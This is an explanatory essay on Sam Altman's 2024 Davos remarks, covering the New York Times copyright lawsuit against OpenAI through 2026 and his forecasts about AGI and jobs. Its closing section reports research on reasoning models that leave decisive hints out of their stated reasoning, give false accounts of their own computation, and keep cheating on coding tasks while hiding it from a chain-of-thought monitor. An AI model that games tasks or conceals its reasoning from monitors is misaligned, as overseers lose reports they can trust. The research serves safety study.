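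The Times was an unusually large single source but still a very small part of the training text. OpenAI could measure its value directly by training the same model with and without Times articles, but it has not published such a comparison. Removing 0.3% of the text would probably make little difference to how well a model writes or reasons. It might matter more for the model's answers about New York politics, or about events that only the Times investigated.

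Zakaria immediately objected that OpenAI might be happy to do without any specific source, but "if you don't train on any data you don't have any facts".

A simplified example shows why both men could be right. Suppose that 1,000 publishers supply equal amounts of similar text, and that a model's score rises by one point each time the amount of text doubles. Removing one publisher lowers the score by about 0.0014 points, which nobody would notice. A thousand losses of that size add up to about 1.4 points, but removing 999 publishers lowers the score by about ten points, because each was replaceable only while the others remained. The same reasoning applies to Altman's comparison with biology textbooks, where the 2,001st teaches a student almost nothing but a student with none would struggle.

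This gives OpenAI a strong position when it negotiates with publishers one at a time. It can truthfully tell each publisher that its articles are worth little to the model, even if OpenAI could not do without the articles of all publishers combined. In evidence to a House of Lords committee that became public the same month, OpenAI said it would be impossible to train leading AI models without copyrighted material.

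Under the fourth fair use factor, courts look beyond one publisher's contribution and consider how similar copying would affect the market if it became widespread. The small marginal value of one publisher's work may reduce what that publisher can charge, but it doesn't make the copying lawful.

Altman did not really answer Zakaria's objection. He predicted that future models would learn more from smaller amounts of better text, and said he wanted "new economic models" to pay people whose work is used for training. If his prediction was right, the best sources would become more valuable to OpenAI.

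### The early rulings and the chat logs

Judge Sidney Stein of the federal court in Manhattan let the main copyright claims go ahead on 26 March 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Copyright Claims Advance in OpenAI Lawsuit* (2025). These were that OpenAI had itself infringed copyright and that it had contributed to infringement by its users. He explained his reasons on 4 April. A claim that the companies had damaged newspapers' trademarks also survived, according to Loeb & Loeb's *New York Times v. Microsoft Corp* (2025), but Stein dismissed the unfair competition claims and some claims about the removal of copyright notices. At this stage he had to assume that the newspapers' allegations were true, so we can infer little from the decision about who will win.

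Other cases joined the Times's, including those brought by the New York Daily News and seven other newspapers, the Center for Investigative Reporting, The Intercept and the technology publisher Ziff Davis. The two sides spent much of the following year arguing over ChatGPT users' conversations, which the publishers wanted to search for copied articles. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds.

In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles the exchange of evidence, ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had chosen to delete. The two sides later agreed to end this duty as of 26 September. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI (2025) protested that the publishers' own expert expected only 0.001% to 0.006% of them, or 200 to 1,200 conversations, to contain anything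 relevant. OpenAI appealed to Stein, lost, and complied.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce parts of Greg Brockman's journal and another 88 million logs, dating from before it installed a filter to block copied text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). On 9 July, the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly misrepresenting its ability to search its training data. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that they accused OpenAI of acting in bad faith. The motion was still pending when both sides filed their main arguments in September.

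### The September 2026 motions

The US government took OpenAI's side first. In a filing on 3 September, the United States (2026) argued that limiting the development of language models through a "misunderstanding of fair use doctrine" would hold back creative and scientific progress and American prosperity. It cited an OpenAI model's disproof of a conjecture in geometry as an example of the progress at stake. The filing does not bind Stein. It also makes a stronger case that language models are beneficial than that their makers could not deliver the same benefits if they paid for the text.

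The next day, OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers all asked Stein for summary judgment, a decision on important questions without a trial. OpenAI's strongest evidence concerns memorised text. Its expert searched the 20 million conversations and found 24 passages copied word for word from the publishers' articles, about one in every 830,000 conversations, according to OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026). The Times's experts found a similar rate. The longest copied passages were 29 and 43 words long.

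The publishers' experts also tried to force the models to repeat articles, using more than 250 million prompts and some models and settings that ordinary ChatGPT users can't reach. OpenAI says they got partial copies of fewer than 2.6% of the articles, and on average less than 4.4% of each. A small percentage of millions of articles can still be a lot, but the figures support OpenAI's January 2024 statement that such copying is rare in normal use, and they make the long passages in the Times's complaint look unrepresentative. They don't measure close paraphrase or settle whether OpenAI could lawfully copy the articles for training.

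The publishers say more than 10.8 million articles are at issue, just over 6 million of them from the Times. OpenAI says the publishers' own experts found only 6.3 million in the training data. In their brief, the publishers ask Stein to rule separately on each stage of copying, from collecting the articles to showing text to users. They are not yet seeking judgment against OpenAI over ChatGPT's answers or its use of web pages to produce them, because they want a decision on the July motion first.

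They also ask him to count damages by article instead of by newspaper issue. If a copyright owner chooses fixed damages, US law normally sets a minimum of $750 for each infringed work, so the minimum for 6 million articles would be about $4.5 billion. The articles date from 1928 to 2024, and the minimum for one issue a day over that period would be less than $30 million.

To show that their text was valuable, the publishers point to OpenAI's efforts to find high-quality pages. Kint (2026), in *AI’s promise does not justify using any means to build it*, argued that these efforts undermine the idea of the web as one undifferentiated mass. Kint runs a trade association to which the Times belongs, but the weighting of WebText2 supports his argument. OpenAI replies that it wanted a broad range of text and did not target news. Both accounts can be true, because a company that looks for well-written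 pages in general will collect a lot of journalism.

The two sides disagree most about harm. The Times passed 12 million subscribers in 2025, and its revenue has grown since ChatGPT appeared. That growth alone proves little, since the Times might have grown faster without ChatGPT. OpenAI's economist, Avi Goldfarb, addressed this problem more directly by comparing individual users' browsing, and found that starting to use ChatGPT did not reduce their visits to the publishers' sites. OpenAI says the publishers' experts criticised his study without producing an estimate of their own. The publishers respond that OpenAI has the burden of proving it did no harm, including to the market for licences.

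They also argue that AI could swamp journalism with cheap imitations. They calculate that generating a million 500-word articles with OpenAI's models would cost about $6,800. A California judge, Vince Chhabria, suggested in 2025 that this kind of indirect competition could count against an AI company, although he ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had not proved it. He and another California judge found AI training transformative, and OpenAI relies heavily on their rulings. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* reported that the Times says higher court precedents should guide Stein instead, and that the authors in those cases had not shown that AI output competed with their work.

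### Display in court

Altman had presented displaying publishers' work as the part of the relationship OpenAI wanted to pay for. In court, the company argues that it doesn't have to pay. It says that when ChatGPT looks up a web page to answer a question, it extracts facts, which nobody owns, and writes a new answer with links. OpenAI can consistently make this argument and still pay publishers, especially if a deal includes longer quotations or a publisher's help. But a publisher that refused OpenAI's terms would have much less bargaining power if the court accepted the argument.

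Altman told Axios that OpenAI could respect an opt-out, but its lawyers now also argue that the publishers gave permission by not using one promptly. OpenAI announced in March 2023 how websites could block ChatGPT's browsing tool. Times employees discussed the announcement on 1 April, but the paper took nearly a year to block the tool.

Altman hoped that displaying publishers' content would "drive traffic" to them, but by one measure that has not gone well. The publishers cite figures from the chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, that in June 2025 OpenAI's crawlers visited 1,500 pages for every reader the company sent back, compared with 18 for Google. The ratio is not a fair measure of ChatGPT's links alone, because the crawlers also collect text for other purposes, including training, though the gap with Google is very large.

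Both sides filed their replies on 23 October. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that six days later the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked to submit a brief supporting neither side. The foundation argued that training the models was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers probably was not. Altman made a similar distinction between training and display at Davos. Stein had not ruled on the motions by early December 2026, and any claims he does not decide could go to trial in 2027.

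## The forecast that AGI would change the world less than expected

Altman made his best-known forecast of the week in the Bloomberg interview. He said AGI might come in the "reasonably close-ish future" but would "change the world much less than we all think", and he used the same words about jobs. The wording is probably right, since CNBC Africa and VentureBeat both quote it this way, while Ben's Bites gives a less complete paraphrase.

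The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-4 is just a preview* gives some of his reasoning. Altman expected no shortage of work, because "people will just do more" as their tools improve. If AI lets a programmer write twice as much code, employers may order twice as much software instead of dismissing half their programmers. He still said that progress would be exponential and that the world would change faster and faster. According to The Decoder, he now predicted milder effects than he had once assumed.

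In the Economist conversation the next day, Altman said that the world would "freak out for two weeks" when AGI came, and that people would then go back to their lives. He seems to have been generalising from GPT-4. Ivison, in *Different views*, quotes him recalling that people had a "two-week freak-out" over that model and then began asking why change was so slow. But GPT-4 is weak evidence about AGI. Altman told the Forum panel that such systems were "often totally wrong", which gave employers a good reason not to replace people with them. That reason would not apply to a system that did most work better than people.

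### Gradual arrival and later change

Other things Altman said that week sound much more dramatic. He told the Forum panel it was easy to imagine AI having "massive effects on the world", and that it "could go very wrong". At the Salesforce event a few hours later, he predicted that within a decade OpenAI would make something "most of you would consider an AGI". He called AI the most powerful tool humans had created and imagined the cost of intelligence falling by a factor of a thousand or a million.

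These statements fit together best if they are about different periods. Altman told The Economist that AGI would be a "surprisingly continuous thing", with each year's model a lot better than the last. If so, the year when people start calling a model AGI may look much like the year before, and the largest effects could come later. He similarly said at the Salesforce event that he hoped to spend the years after AGI "watching this wonderful world start to unfold".

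Altman had expressed a similar idea before. *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, his 2023 essay, described the first AGI as "just a point along the continuum of intelligence", and in it he argued that society should adjust to powerful AI step by step. His gravest warning there, which VentureBeat quotes, was that "a misaligned superintelligent AGI could cause grievous harm to the world". That warning was about AI far more capable than people, so Altman could still believe it and expect little to happen when AGI first arrived. The Bloomberg forecast is harder to reconcile with his promise in the essay that AGI would help by "turbocharging the global economy".

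Gradual arrival doesn't explain why jobs would change so little, though. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as outperforming people at most economically valuable work. Employers would either use it, which would change many jobs, or have some reason not to.

Altman offered one possible reason when Zakaria asked what people would still be best at. He said that people care about other people. Chess had never been more popular, he said, even though computers had long ago beaten the best players, and almost nobody watched two AIs play each other. He expected everyone's job to become a little more like his own, deciding what should happen and coordinating the people who did it. Hetzner (2024), in *ChatGPT’s creator Sam Altman was asked what humans would still do better*, thought that nobody on the panel had a convincing answer. The chess example shows that some work keeps its value because a person does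 it, but few customers care whether a person processes their insurance claim.

Slow adoption is a better reason for the forecast. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the AI company Cohere, agreed at Davos that very capable AI was coming soon, but told CNBC that companies might need "decades" to integrate it fully. Altman later emphasized this explanation more.

### How people read the forecast

VentureBeat described Altman's tone as "noticeably softened". It pointed out that Davos audiences care more about economics than futurism, and that OpenAI had just replaced a board that worried a great deal about dangerous AI. CNBC Africa noted that Altman had changed his message since governments began considering regulating companies like his. In 2023 he had told ABC News that he was "a little bit scared" of AI. Futurism's *Close-Ish Future News* contrasted him with others at Davos who predicted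 dramatic job losses starting that year, and remarked that his wealth allowed him to be relaxed.

Altman had a commercial reason to be reassuring, since OpenAI wanted employers to buy its products. But he still told the Forum panel, in front of much the same business audience, that it was good that people were afraid of the technology's downsides.

Ivison contrasted the forecast with the International Monetary Fund's warning that 40% of the world's jobs could be "adversely impacted". *Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga and colleagues, 2024), the IMF's own paper, was milder. It classed about 40% of jobs worldwide, and 60% in rich countries, as "exposed" to AI, meaning that AI could do or help with many of their tasks. It estimated that about half of the exposed jobs in rich countries would benefit. Altman could have accepted these estimates, because they don't forecast how many people will lose their jobs.

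### Later versions

At Stanford University in the spring of 2024, Altman limited the forecast to the short term. In a clip published as Stanford eCorner's *The Subtle Dangers of AGI* (2024), he said that major technologies change the world less than people expect at first and more in the long run, and that he thought AGI would do the same. He worried that society might not work out a new social contract quickly enough.

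In an interview at a New York Times conference that December, Altman said he expected AGI "sooner than most people in the world think" and thought it would "matter much less". Heath (2024), in *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*, took this as an attempt to lower expectations. Altman added that many of the safety concerns OpenAI had raised would not arise at the moment of AGI. The episode notes for The New York Times' *DealBook Summit* (2024) describe AGI as "a machine that can do anything the human brain can do". It is hard to see how such a machine could matter little, so the claim is plausible only for something considerably weaker.

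A year later Altman suggested that this weaker milestone had already passed. He said on a podcast that AGI "kinda went whooshing by" and that "it didn't change the world that much", though it would in the long term. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"* also reports that he proposed a new target, superintelligence, which he defined as a system that could run a country, a major company or a very large laboratory better than any person, even a person with AI to help. This change of terms makes the Davos forecast much easier to defend, because it assigns the dramatic effects to superintelligence.

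He wavered more on jobs. Fortune (2025) reported him saying in January 2025 that eventually "the whole economy transforms", though people always find new work. In *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay from later that year, he expected "whole classes of jobs going away", but also that people would find new things to do and that the gradual changes would only in hindsight seem to "have amounted to something big". PC Gamer quotes him saying in 2025 that some areas of work, such as customer support, were "just, like, totally gone". In October he said there was a significant probability that "the social contract has to change significantly", according to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*.

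By May 2026 Altman had told a banking conference that OpenAI had been "roughly right" about the technology since 2022 but "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects. Claims Journal's *OpenAI’s Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to ‘Jobs Apocalypse’* (2026) reports that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then. That expectation is strange, because he had predicted at Davos that jobs would change less than people thought. Most likely he never held the Davos view very firmly, as his statements in 2025 suggest.

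In August he gave inertia as the reason. He told the podcaster David Senra that people keep buying from the same companies and working in the same ways, so "we've all been too ambitious on timelines". The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment* reports that he included himself, since he still spent hours on his own messages when he had a better way to deal with them. He thought inertia was "probably a good feature of human society", according to Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman says AI industry has ‘not done a very good job’* (2026). He also didn't expect people to spend the time saved on leisure. Tangermann (2026), in *Sam Altman Says Even the Power of AI Will Never Lead to...*, quotes him predicting that after superintelligence people would be "much busier than we thought we were supposed to be".

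### The evidence to December 2026

We can't score the Davos forecast as right or wrong. It applies only once AGI exists, and people disagree about whether it does. When Altman proposed that AGI had gone by, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was still saying the world was on the verge of it. The forecast also has no date or measure of change, and "than we all think" could refer to almost any expectation. We can test a looser claim, that very capable AI has so far changed work less than you would expect from its abilities.

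The evidence on jobs is mixed. Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) on a study by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US. The study found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had on the pre-pandemic trend. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The study attributed the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and named AI as a possible cause.

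That would be a serious loss for people starting their careers, but it is only about 1% of all American jobs. The study also can't show how much of it AI caused. A pre-pandemic trend may be a poor guide to what would have happened after a pandemic hiring boom and a steep rise in interest rates. GPT-4 was a month old in April 2023, so AI can hardly have caused the first part of the decline. On the other hand, someone looking for jobs that AI has "eliminated", as Altman was in May, can easily miss a hiring gap.

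Software is a clearer example of how a large change in one task can become a small change in the final product. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured AI's effect at successive stages of programmers' work. They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

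A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a release takes ten weeks, with 3.6 spent writing code and the rest spent deciding what to build, checking it and getting it approved. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast (a 180% increase), the coding takes about 1.3 weeks and the whole release 7.7, so the team can make 30% more releases a year. Even if coding took no time, the increase would be only 56% unless AI also sped up the other 6.4 weeks. The real causes may be different, and the number of releases doesn't measure their quality. Still, the results support Altman's forecast for now, though it could fail if AI learns to do the other stages too.

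The forecast looks weakest in AI research. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), OpenAI estimated how often its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, finished research work that its staff had given them. In October 2026, agents completed without help 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models to users.

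The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days, although OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower. The trend in success rates could be biased in either direction because researchers choose which tasks to give agents. They may have learned to avoid tasks that agents fail at, or they may have begun to give them harder ones. Completing 46% of short tasks also doesn't make a research project 46% faster, for the same reason that faster coding doesn't increase releases proportionally.

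At Davos, Altman excluded science from this forecast. He told Axios that AI would "vastly accelerate the rate of scientific discovery", though not in 2024, and that this would be "a big, big deal". He hoped AI would make discoveries within five or ten years, and it did so sooner. By September 2026, an OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture in geometry. Faster AI research could also hasten the larger change he expects later. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that perhaps the most significant thing about advanced AI was its use in AI research, which might one day allow a decade's research to be done in a year.

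### Alignment and AI that explains itself

Altman had good reason to doubt that the alignment methods of January 2024 would work on much more powerful systems. The main method was to have people compare a model's answers and then train the model to produce the kind they preferred. This works only while people can tell which answer is better. In 2023 OpenAI had set up a team under Sutskever and Jan Leike to find methods for AI smarter than its supervisors, and had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, when both men left.

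In August 2026 Altman told Senra that OpenAI had made more progress on safety than critics expected, and credited the release of models to real users. He did not expect safety work to get easier as models overtook the smartest people. OpenAI had already slowed development of one model, Astra, and was rewriting its safety rules. Allen (2026), in *Sam Altman's sobering siren*, reported warnings from leading figures in AI of "even more ominous AI behavior" within weeks or months. At Davos, Altman had defended early releases as a way to make mistakes while AI's impact was still small. By October 2026 he was saying the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer*.

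Altman had been more hopeful at the Forum panel that AI systems would explain their reasoning as people do, in steps that others can judge. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that writes out its reasoning in steps before it answers. But users saw only a summary, and later research gives good reason to doubt that even the full text shows how a model reached its answer.

Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested this at Anthropic. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning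 that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. A reader who judged the steps as Altman proposed could have found every step sensible and still not known why the model chose its answer.

Altman also predicted that people would be able to "X-ray the brain of an AI" better than a human brain. Researchers have since looked inside a model and found at least one false explanation of its own reasoning. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced the computations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. People often misdescribe their own thinking too, so Altman's comparison between AI and human explanations may also apply to false ones.

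Written reasoning is more informative when a model needs it to solve the problem. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used a second model to look for cheating on programming tasks. It caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the first model's reasoning, and 60% when it saw only the actions. But when the researchers trained the first model to avoid reasoning that looked bad, it kept cheating and stopped mentioning it. More encouragingly, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* (2026) found that models were much worse at following instructions about their reasoning, such as to avoid a certain word, than at following similar instructions about their final answers. This makes it harder for them to hide a plan, but it doesn't help with the hints in Chen's experiment, which the models may have left out without meaning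 to hide them.
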